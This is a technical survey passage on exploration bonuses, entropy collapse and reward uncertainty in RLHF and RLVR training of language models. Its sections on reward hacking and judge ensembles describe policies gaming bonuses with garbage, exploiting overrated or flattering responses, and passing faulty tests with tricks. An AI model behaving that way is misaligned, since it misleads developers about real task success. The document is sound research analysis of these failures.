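Information gain gives the right result in this case. The display reveals nothing about the alarm and earns no bonus, so the optimal policy is to inspect under any finite scoring period and any discount factor below 1. The Brier score, which sums the squared changes in the agent's probabilities, leads to the same choice. But if the agent adds up its bonuses over unlimited time without a discount, inspecting and only listening score equally on both objectives, because an agent that only listens eventually collects the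 full two bits of information too.

Two other measures of belief change lead the agent to inspect here but fail in other cases. Suppose there are four unknown yes-or-no facts, and the agent can learn either all four at once or only three, one at a time. One measure adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Under this measure, the three facts earn 1 each, for a total of 3, while learning all four at once earns only 1.875, so the agent maximises its bonus by learning less in more steps. Information gain gives 3 bits for the three facts and 4 bits for all four.

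Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are a finite number of possible worlds, each with some probability at the start, total information gain and the total Brier score without a discount always rank a policy higher if it strictly improves exploration. They also construct a score that does this for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute this score.

This standard for good exploration is strict because it is based on the worst possible world. With the example's alarm probabilities, ten silent checks reduce the chance of a later ring to about 0.1%. By then, an agent that skipped inspection would be nearly sure of the right answer in most cases, and would be badly wrong only if the alarm rang very late. The example also depends on an irreversible choice, whereas in many environments the agent could play first and inspect afterwards.

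The result's main limitation is that it covers only optimal policies. Viteri and colleagues worked out which policies maximise each objective but did not train an agent from experience. During training, an agent might inspect the alarm by chance in an early run and keep what it learned, even if its final policy chooses the display. The proof does show that better optimisation alone would not fix these bonuses in this environment, because an agent that maximises them perfectly leaves the alarm unchecked.

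## What do exploration bonuses do in language-model training?

A game agent finds something new by going to a new place, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is writing a response it would rarely write. Developers have tried bonuses for this in two settings. In RLHF with fresh human labels, they want people to see kinds of responses nobody has compared yet. In RLVR, where a program checks every answer, they want to stop the policy from settling on one way of solving problems before it has tried others.

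### Getting people to compare unfamiliar responses

In online RLHF, passive sampling wastes annotators' effort. If the policy produces a better kind of answer once in 10,000 samples, then 10,000 new comparisons of two responses each contain about two examples of it.

One remedy is to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each response, for example by training several reward models and measuring their disagreement, but this takes a lot of computation for large models. Three methods from 2024 avoid the estimate: XPO, which is Xie and colleagues' exploratory preference optimisation, SELM (self-exploring language models) and VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation). They build optimism into the fitting of the reward model. SELM and VPO start from an objective of this form, and XPO reaches a similar method by another derivation:

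$$\min_r\;\Big[\,L(r)\;-\;\kappa\,\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

$L(r)$ is the usual loss on human choices, and the second term, with weight $\kappa$, is the bonus. It favours scores that would give some policy a high reward. The comparisons already determine the scores of familiar responses, so the bonus should mainly raise the scores of responses that nobody has compared, which the policy then generates.

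### Why the usual bonus cancels out

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that this objective doesn't work as intended. With a KL penalty, the best policy has a known formula, and putting it into the bonus gives

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding five points to every score raises this quantity by five but changes neither the loss on human choices nor the best policy. The bonus can therefore grow without raising any response's score relative to another's.

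To take out this freedom, the proof expresses the scores through the policy they lead to, as DPO does, so that $e^{r/\beta}$ becomes $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The bonus is then

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log\sum_y\pi(y\mid x) = \beta\log 1 = 0$$

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses probabilities of 50% each, and the policy assigns them 90% and 10%. The ratios of policy probability to reference probability are 1.8 and 0.2, and their average under the reference model is 1. The average is also 1 for a policy that assigns 10% and 90%. The bonus is zero for every policy, so training with it leads to the same set of policies as training without it.

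Replacing the KL penalty with a related measure of distance makes the problem worse. With the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the reference model's responses. This average is zero if the policy matches the reference model and negative otherwise, so the bonus pulls the policy back to the responses the reference model already gives. The paper proves the same result for a broad family of such penalties.

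The proof applies to the objective as written, but the methods people ran adjust it in ways that avoid the problem. SELM subtracts the average score of the reference model's responses inside the bonus. The KL part still cancels, leaving the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses from the reference model, which rewards the policy for making those responses less likely. XPO ends up with the same term. VPO assumes that scores average zero over some fixed set of responses, which rules out adding five points to every score. In practice, it uses the responses that lost their comparisons as that set, although their scores may not average zero.

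### What the corrected bonus achieves

The corrected version, the general exploratory bonus, puts this pressure into the objective on purpose. Under the ordinary KL penalty, its simplest form is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

The bonus pushes each response down with a strength equal to its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If three responses have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, it pushes the first down 90 times as hard as the third. Probabilities add up to 1, so the probability that the common response loses goes to the rarer ones. The researchers apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, because otherwise it could also make preferred responses less likely. The bonus needs no additional sampling.

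The bonus uses rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, but the two can differ. Gibberish, for example, is rare under any reference model even though it is clearly bad, so the comparisons and the KL penalty have to keep the policy from producing it.

The researchers trained two models for three rounds with each method. These are the percentages of comparisons that the trained policies won against their starting models:

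| Method | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Uncorrected bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| Corrected bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The uncorrected bonus made no difference, as expected from the proof. The three older methods, XPO, SELM and VPO, each slightly beat training without a bonus on one model, but on the other each either lost to it or barely matched it. The corrected bonus gained between one and three points on both. A reward model, not people, supplied all the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the results. The variety of the responses hardly changed. In the last round, 84.2% of four-token sequences were distinct without the bonus, and 84.2% to 84.5% with it.

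A second experiment suited the bonus's purpose better because good responses were rare under the reference model. The researchers took about 17,000 mathematics problems, removed the roughly 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, and trained on the other 12,000, using a program to check the answers. On three mathematics benchmarks, the trained policy solved 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts without the bonus and 61.9% to 62.8% with it. This gain was larger than in the first experiment.

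### Entropy collapse

RLVR usually makes a policy's choices narrower as training goes on. Researchers track this with policy entropy, which for each token is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90–10 choice 0.33, and a 99–1 choice 0.06. The average over all tokens often drops sharply early in training, and this is called entropy collapse.

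Cui and colleagues explained the drop in 2025. As Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, summarise the result, a small update changes the entropy at one position by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in a token's raw score. If training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls. Moving a 90–10 choice to 95–5 lowers it from 0.33 to 0.20, while moving it to 85–15 raises it to 0.42. Most of the drop comes from a small share of tokens with very large covariances.

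GRPO's advantages average zero within a group, but the effects of rewarded and penalised responses on entropy don't cancel out. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Base consistently gave higher probability to responses with a positive advantage than to those with a negative one. Reinforcing an already likely response reduces entropy more than penalising an unlikely one increases it. The reinforced response then comes up more often and gets reinforced again.

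One method controls entropy by leaving some responses out of training. If entropy is below the target, the policy learns only from responses with negative advantages, and if it is above the target, only from those with positive advantages. The method worked best when the target started high and declined steadily to a slightly lower level. With this schedule, the policy solved 50% more problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, within 32 attempts than it did with ordinary training, and it kept improving for up to four times as long.

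The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds entropy to the objective. It works in games with a dozen or so actions but is hard to use with a large vocabulary. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens typically have a probability above one in a million at any given step. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so at every step the bonus pushes the policy towards the many tokens that make no sense in context. Once the model picks one, the rest of the response builds on it. If each token has only a 0.01% chance of being nonsensical, a response of 8,000 tokens has a 55% chance of containing at least one. In one of the paper's runs, a bonus with a weight of 0.05 drove the policy towards choosing tokens uniformly at random.

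Hu and colleagues try to get variety between responses rather than within them. They add a random number from 1 to 10 to the prompt for half of the rollouts. Training rewards the policy for being confident when the prompt includes a number and mildly rewards entropy when it doesn't. This raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 1.7 to 4.2 points over GRPO on four models. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On one of the four models, the average over five benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points.

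### Entropy doesn't predict performance

Yu and colleagues tested whether policies that keep more entropy do better, as they should if lost entropy limits training. They trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, under six objectives that affect entropy differently. Policies with more entropy were not consistently more accurate. One objective drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its policies still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The most accurate 3-billion-parameter policy had one of the lowest entropies. Each model was trained only once under each objective, so small differences between objectives mean little, but the results at near-zero entropy are hard to attribute to chance.

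Their explanation is that one number mixes several kinds of variety. If a program marks each response $Y$ as right or wrong, and $p$ is the probability of a right one, the entropy over whole responses splits exactly into

$$H(Y) = H(\text{right or wrong}) + p\,H(Y\mid\text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

A policy's entropy can fall even as it gains more ways of being right. For example, a policy might be right half the time, always in the same way, and otherwise give one of eight equally likely wrong answers. Its entropy is then $1 + 0 + 0.5\times 3 = 2.5$ bits. If training makes it always right, using two methods equally often, its entropy falls to 1 bit. In all 12 trained policies, token entropy was higher in wrong responses than in right ones, so a method that preserves entropy may mostly preserve uncertainty about wrong answers.

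### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose the starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes this to 90% and 0%:

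| Policy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% | 86% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Judged by single attempts, training has nearly tripled the model's ability. Judged by 64 attempts, the model has lost a problem.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported a milder version of this pattern in mathematics. Trained models did better when allowed few attempts per problem (small *k*), but the starting models matched or overtook them when allowed many. They concluded that current RLVR mainly makes models more likely to use reasoning that the starting model could already produce.

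One reply is *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then allowed it up to five searches per attempt. Some questions required a second search based on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On 100 of these, the trained model had a slightly lower single-attempt success rate (33.5% against 36.3%), but it solved 81 within 64 attempts, compared with 77 for the starting model. It newly solved five questions and no longer solved one. On mathematics problems without a tool, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three.

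This is the opposite of Yue and colleagues' pattern, but the numbers are small. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, since a model that solves it 1% of the time would fail all 64 in 53% of cases. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the result by saying that training shifted probability towards search strategies the starting model already had, so what they call a wider range of abilities is close to what Yue and colleagues call sharpening. A response with a probability of one in a million is possible but out of reach in practice, and much of the dispute is about whether making it common counts as a new ability.

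Another way to look for new abilities is to train a model on one subject and test it on another. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The starting model solved 16%. Imitating another model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23%, and reinforcement learning on puzzles raised it to 29%.

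They also counted how often the policy took each kind of reasoning step. Reinforcement learning doubled the length of uninterrupted runs of calculating and checking. But the policy proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned one approach to try another 80% less often. Training had made it better at carrying out a plan but less inclined to change it.

### What the bonus pays for

An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty in general. It depends on the probabilities of all next tokens, not on the token the policy draws, so it adds no extra penalty for a confident mistake. Newer bonuses depend on the particular response.

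In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count how often each kind of reasoning occurred. They turned each response into a vector and sorted the vectors into cells, as count-based methods do with game screens. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts couldn't distinguish different lines of reasoning.

They then paid for surprise, measured by how unlikely the response was under the policy that wrote it:

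$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

$T$ is the length of the response in tokens. This is the logarithm of its perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\Big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the scale of the bonus, the weight $\omega$ shrinks during training, and $\kappa$ caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then with $\omega = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$ the bonus can't exceed 0.5. Right answers then score between 1 and 1.5 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5, so even a very unusual wrong answer scores below every right one. Among wrong answers, the confident ones get the lowest rewards. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points on AIME problems. They also found that under plain GRPO the policy's confidence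 gradually stopped predicting whether its answers were right, and that the bonus reduced this problem.

The cap can fail, however, because GRPO compares responses only with others in the same group. If all four responses are wrong and three get a bonus of 0.1 while the strangest gets 0.4, the strangest has an advantage of +1.73, so training makes that wrong response more likely.

Giving the bonus only to correct responses closes this gap. Maniparambil and colleagues reward a correct response more if it has a low probability under a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Because the copy is frozen, the standard of novelty stays the same as the policy changes. Their bonus brought tentative ideas and changes of approach back towards their earlier frequency, and raised the share of OlymMATH-Hard problems solved within 32 attempts from 29% to 36%. Single-attempt accuracy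 rose modestly.

| Response | Entropy bonus | Capped perplexity bonus | Novelty of correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar | Doesn't depend on the token drawn | Small | Small |
| Right, unusual | Doesn't depend on the token drawn | Large, up to the cap | Large |
| Wrong, familiar | Doesn't depend on the token drawn | Small | None |
| Wrong, unusual | Doesn't depend on the token drawn | Large, up to the cap | None |

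A policy can also learn to keep its options open without any bonus. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train directly for the best of *K* attempts. A response's advantage is the average best score of sets of *K* responses that include it, minus the average for sets that don't. For groups of four, this gives:

| Scores in the group | Ordinary advantage, right / wrong | Advantage for the best of two, right / wrong |
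|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / −0.33 | 1 / −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 / −0.67 | 0.33 / −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

Here the ordinary advantage is the score minus the average of the other three, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Once three of the four responses are right, any two of them include a success, so that problem stops changing the policy and training concentrates on problems the policy rarely solves. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method solved 5.2% more problems within 256 attempts than an earlier method with the same goal. It has no bonus to tune, but it was tested on problems whose answers a program could check. With a learned reward, the highest of *K* scores is also the one most likely to be too high.

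### Exploring with one model and keeping another

An exploration bonus changes the model that developers want to keep, whatever behavior it rewards. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) argues that this is why novelty bonuses have had limited success in language models. A game agent starts with no knowledge, while a language model starts with a great deal that a mathematics reward doesn't measure. If the bonus damages that knowledge, the reward doesn't fall, so training doesn't repair the damage.

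They therefore train two models from the same starting point. The *explorer* gets a novelty bonus, and the *student*, which is the model they keep, never does. The process has three stages:

1. The explorer trains for 200 steps and earns a bonus for correct responses that are novel. Novelty is the RND error on the explorer's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing the text, averaged over the response at three depths of the network.
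2. A filter keeps correct responses that end within the length limit and don't repeat themselves. It takes only the shortest one for each problem and at most 500 in all.
3. The student learns to imitate these responses and then trains for 100 steps with the correctness reward alone.

The baseline is 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens in successful responses gain probability faster. For Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these are the average percentages of problems solved on five mathematics benchmarks:

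| Training | In one attempt | Within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.42 | 73.82 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 |
| DAPO with the bonus in its reward | 45.08 | 74.43 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.28 | 76.24 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.81 | 83.04 |

The methods ranked in the same order by single-attempt score on two other models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Adding the bonus directly to the reward gave scores about half a point lower than plain DAPO. It also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction following below the starting model's. Punjwani and Goldblum describe these drops as modest.

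The table is also relevant to the sharpening dispute. Ordinary DAPO improved on the starting model by 2.2 points in one attempt but by only 0.8 within 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues describe the same narrowing of the gap as attempts increase. With one round of separate exploration, the gains were 5.5 and 4.0 points, and with several rounds they were 8.4 and 9.2, so the gap no longer narrowed.

It is less clear how much of this is due to novelty. Two other measures of novelty, one based on the distance to similar past responses and one on a running estimate of how responses vary, gave 47.37 and 48.06 instead of 48.93. The first is hardly better than training DAPO for longer. The other stages matter too. On the 2024 AIME, the student scored 52.76 after the full process, but slightly below DAPO's 50.05 when the researchers left out either the filter or the final reinforcement learning. Imitating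 short, clean solutions could help by itself, as could the student's lower learning rate. Running the same process with the bonus's weight set to zero would isolate its effect.

More exploration also stopped helping beyond some point. With the bonus at four times its usual weight, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, compared with 8.5 for DAPO. The student trained on the explorer's filtered responses kept little of this variety, giving only 7.9.

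The harm from the direct bonus seems to contradict the result of Maniparambil and colleagues, whose model solved seven more problems in 100 when they also added a bonus for correct responses directly to the reward. The two experiments differ in the measure of novelty, the training algorithm, the starting model and the test. In the puzzle experiment, reinforcement learning had also suppressed specific habits that the test problems needed, and a bonus could restore them.

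Zhai and colleagues' search agent had less need for an exploration bonus. They trained a second version that received an extra 0.1 points whenever it retrieved a set of pages that no other rollout in the batch had found. Compared with the starting model, this version gained four questions and lost three, while the version without the bonus gained five and lost one. Training without the bonus had already kept the agent's searches varied, with 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 for the starting model. Much of the change in this agent was in how it reasoned about the pages it found, so a bonus for finding different pages may have rewarded the wrong behavior.

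### Do bonuses increase reward hacking?

A policy can collect a bonus without doing anything useful, especially if wrong answers also earn it. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all rollouts, training became unstable because a model could raise its reward by "generating novel garbage". Dai and colleagues added their cap for the same reason, and the drift towards random tokens under an entropy bonus is a similar failure. Capping the bonus, shrinking its weight and giving it only for correct answers all make this gaming harder.

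Exploration bonuses do little to correct flaws in the original reward, and they can make the policy more likely to find them. Suppose the policy writes a response that the reward overrates once in ten million draws. A run of a million rollouts then has about a 10% chance of sampling it. If a bonus makes unusual responses ten times as common, the chance rises to 63%. Once the policy has sampled the response, the original reward reinforces it, even if the bonus later fades.

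Rewarding novelty only in correct answers could even make this worse. A program that uses a trick to pass faulty tests counts as correct, and it is also novel the first time the policy tries the trick, so it gets both rewards. The explorer's filter relies on the same check, so the trick could end up in the student's examples. Because the filter keeps the shortest solution, it might favour a trick that avoids solving the problem.

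There are also reasons to expect the opposite. When every response in a group shares a rewarded bad habit, the reward doesn't push the policy away from it, but a novelty bonus would favour a response without it. In RLHF with fresh labels, exploration is partly meant to find overrated responses so that people can mark them down, if they recognise the fault. How the developers treat uncertainty determines whether the labels arrive in time and whether the policy should seek out uncertain responses at all.

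There is very little direct evidence on whether exploration bonuses make a policy more likely to exploit flaws in its reward. The closest measurement is Punjwani and Goldblum's test of whether a response's reasoning supports its final answer. Explorers typically got worse at this during training, though the decline was mild by the last round, and the students largely avoided it. A right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it may mean that the policy satisfied the check without solving the problem, but it may also just be careless writing. The experiments described here measured accuracy, coverage and variety, but none trained a policy with and without a bonus on a reward with known flaws and counted how many flaws it exploited.

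## Should uncertainty about the reward attract a model or repel it?

If a response is unlike any that people have compared, the reward model's score for it is little better than a guess. Asking people about it would improve the reward model more than another comparison of familiar responses, which is a reason for the policy to try it. But a high score for it is more likely to be wrong, which is a reason to avoid it. Exploration bonuses raise the scores of unfamiliar responses, while pessimistic methods lower them, sometimes using the same measure of unfamiliarity.

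Standard RLHF ignores uncertainty about the reward, so it neither attracts nor repels the model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as maximising the estimated reward "blindly", as if it were the true one. In its example, one of two responses has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Standard training favours that response, however small the difference.

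### One formula with two signs

A reward model that expresses uncertainty gives each response a range of possible rewards, each with a probability. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out which single number should then replace the score in the usual objective with a KL penalty:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \pm\,\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\pm r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

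The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the possible rewards of the response. Plus signs give an optimistic score and minus signs a pessimistic one.

The optimistic version follows from the exact solution of RLHF, which multiplies a response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is uncertain, this multiplier can be averaged over the possible rewards and converted back into a reward. Suppose a response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The two multipliers are 1 and about 55, and their average of 28 corresponds to a guaranteed reward of 1.66. This is higher than the average reward of 1 because the exponential gives the good outcome more weight.

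The pessimistic version adds an adversary who can make the bad outcome more likely, but at a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. In the same example, the adversary does best by raising the chance of a zero reward to 98%. The average reward plus the penalty is then 0.34, which is as far below 1 as the optimistic score is above it.

If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula simplifies to

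$$\tilde r = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, two responses compare as follows:

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Familiar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, then with the same information from the reward model, the optimal policy favours the unfamiliar response by about 11 to 1 under optimism and the familiar one by about 5 to 1 under pessimism.

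Here $\beta$ sets both the KL penalty and the strength of the adversary. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both for simplicity and note that the two need not be equal. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty for uncertainty very large. At $\beta = 0.05$, a standard deviation of 1 lowers a response's score by 10 points.

### What decides the sign

A developer needs a reason beyond wanting the highest average reward to add either a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty. If the means in the table are right and nothing further depends on the choice, the unfamiliar response is better by 0.2 points.

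Optimism can help because people may label the response. Suppose the unfamiliar response is worth either 0 or 2, with equal chances, while the familiar one is certainly worth 0.8. If people judge the unfamiliar response correctly after one trial, the policy can use the better of the two from then on. That gives 1.4 points per response on average, compared with 1 for always using the unfamiliar response without learning its value. A trial can be worthwhile even if the unfamiliar response looks worse on average. If it is worth −0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, trying it once loses 0.3 points on average, but each later response gains an average of 0.35.

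The argument for pessimism is that searching for the highest estimated reward favours overestimates (the optimiser's curse), which go uncorrected without new labels. If 1,000 options are equally good and their estimates are unbiased with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate is about 3.2 points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives an upper limit on the overestimate when the score is an average over several judges. If the error of that average has light tails and no bias, the best-scoring of $K$ responses is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ bounds the spread of the error.

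The penalty needed therefore depends on how widely the policy searches. If all 1,000 unfamiliar responses are actually worth 0, the pessimistic formula at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the best score from 3.2 to 2.2, which is still higher than the familiar response's 0.79. The formula assumes that the reward model's uncertainty is calibrated. A calibrated model would already have moved those 1,000 scores towards 0, but attaching an error bar to a raw score leaves the score unchanged.

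*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that the answer depends on whether the setting is online or offline. An unfamiliar option is a good target for exploration online, where the agent will learn its value, but the agent should avoid it offline, where nothing will reveal its true reward. For language models, this favors optimism when people will label the responses the policy finds and those labels can correct the reward model's errors, and pessimism when the reward model is fixed or the response goes straight to users.

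### When labels come late or repeat the error

Periodic RLHF falls between these cases because people label the policy's responses, but the reward model stays frozen between rounds. During that time, an optimistic score can teach the policy to repeat an overrated response before anyone sees it. Developers could avoid this by using one policy with the optimistic score to collect comparisons and training another with the pessimistic score for release. Punjwani and Goldblum similarly separate the explorer from the student.

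Labels also don't help if the raters share the reward model's bias. Suppose the unfamiliar response in the table is a flattering reply with a true reward of −1 that raters would give 1, and the familiar response is a candid reply. Before anyone labels the flattery, its pessimistic score is 0, and the candid reply wins with 0.79. After many comparisons, the reward model still gives the flattery a mean of 1, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, so its pessimistic score rises to 0.99 and it wins. Optimism would have led the policy to the flattery sooner, and the labels would then have removed the uncertainty that pessimism relies on.

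Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone cannot expose an error that all the judges share. If five judges give a reply 3 points, the reply may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 with every judge overrating it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is any statistic calculated from them. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as a test of whether the reply's advice worked.

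Even this evidence can mislead if the outside measure has random errors, because comparing the judges with it makes them appear to share an error that they don't have. Two outside measures with unrelated errors can remove this effect. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two learned judges from different model families, the judges' rankings agreed only moderately on mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.42) and tended to disagree on open-ended prompts (−0.21), where developers most need a learned reward.

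When feedback comes from a deployed chatbot, the response reaches a user before anyone labels it. The label may improve later answers, but a bad response can still harm the user who rated it. That harm is small for an unusual joke and can be large for an unusual medical recommendation, so the case for optimism depends on the topic as well as on whether feedback arrives.

In RLVR, a program checks every response immediately, so trying unusual ones takes little effort. But if the program fails to catch a wrong answer, it will accept that answer every time, as biased raters would.

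### Why several reward models make the same mistake

Either sign requires a measure of uncertainty, often the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the models' scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special cases of the pessimistic formula. A very large $\beta$ gives the average, a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score, and a normal distribution gives the variance penalty.

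Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −1:

| Rule | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Pessimistic formula | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average minus variance/$(2\beta)$ | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance penalty puts the response's score below the lowest score from any model, which nothing in the ensemble justifies. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

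In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much ensembles help. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time.

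This variety made ensembles useful. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, summaries chosen by best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning won 87.3% of the time, and one whose members had different pretraining won 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ensembles also did better under an independent judge model, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation in the reinforcement learning runs than the larger reward model's did.

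Ensembles didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat assistant against the ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries became twice as long. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, answers became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Training against each member separately produced the same changes.

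Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the cases that are hard to decide, but underestimate it far from the training data. Suppose five reward models trained on short summaries have learned to add about 0.1 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across the models. For a summary with 60 extra words, they add 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. At $\beta = 0.5$ the variance penalty is only 0.36 points, although none of the models was trained on summaries of that length.

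Disagreement can even point in the wrong direction. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a shared part, which survives averaging, and an individual part, which averaging reduces. Take an ensemble of four and two responses:

| Response | Standard deviation of shared error | Standard deviation of individual errors | Measured variance between judges | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
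| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty lowers the score by an average of 0.04 points for A and 1 point for B, although the average score is much less reliable for A.

If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 1.8 independent ones.

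They also compared rules for combining five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. The ensemble chose correct answers slightly more often than the average single judge and overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat a plain average at finding correct answers, but the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed modest differences.

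Poor measures of uncertainty also weaken optimism. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment in which Gleave and Irving selected comparisons for labelling when an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

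### Curiosity turned into caution

Yu and colleagues measure unfamiliarity with a single reward model. They adapt random network distillation (RND), which uses a predictor's error in copying a random network as a novelty bonus. In their version, the predictor learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical responses. The error then becomes a penalty:

$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

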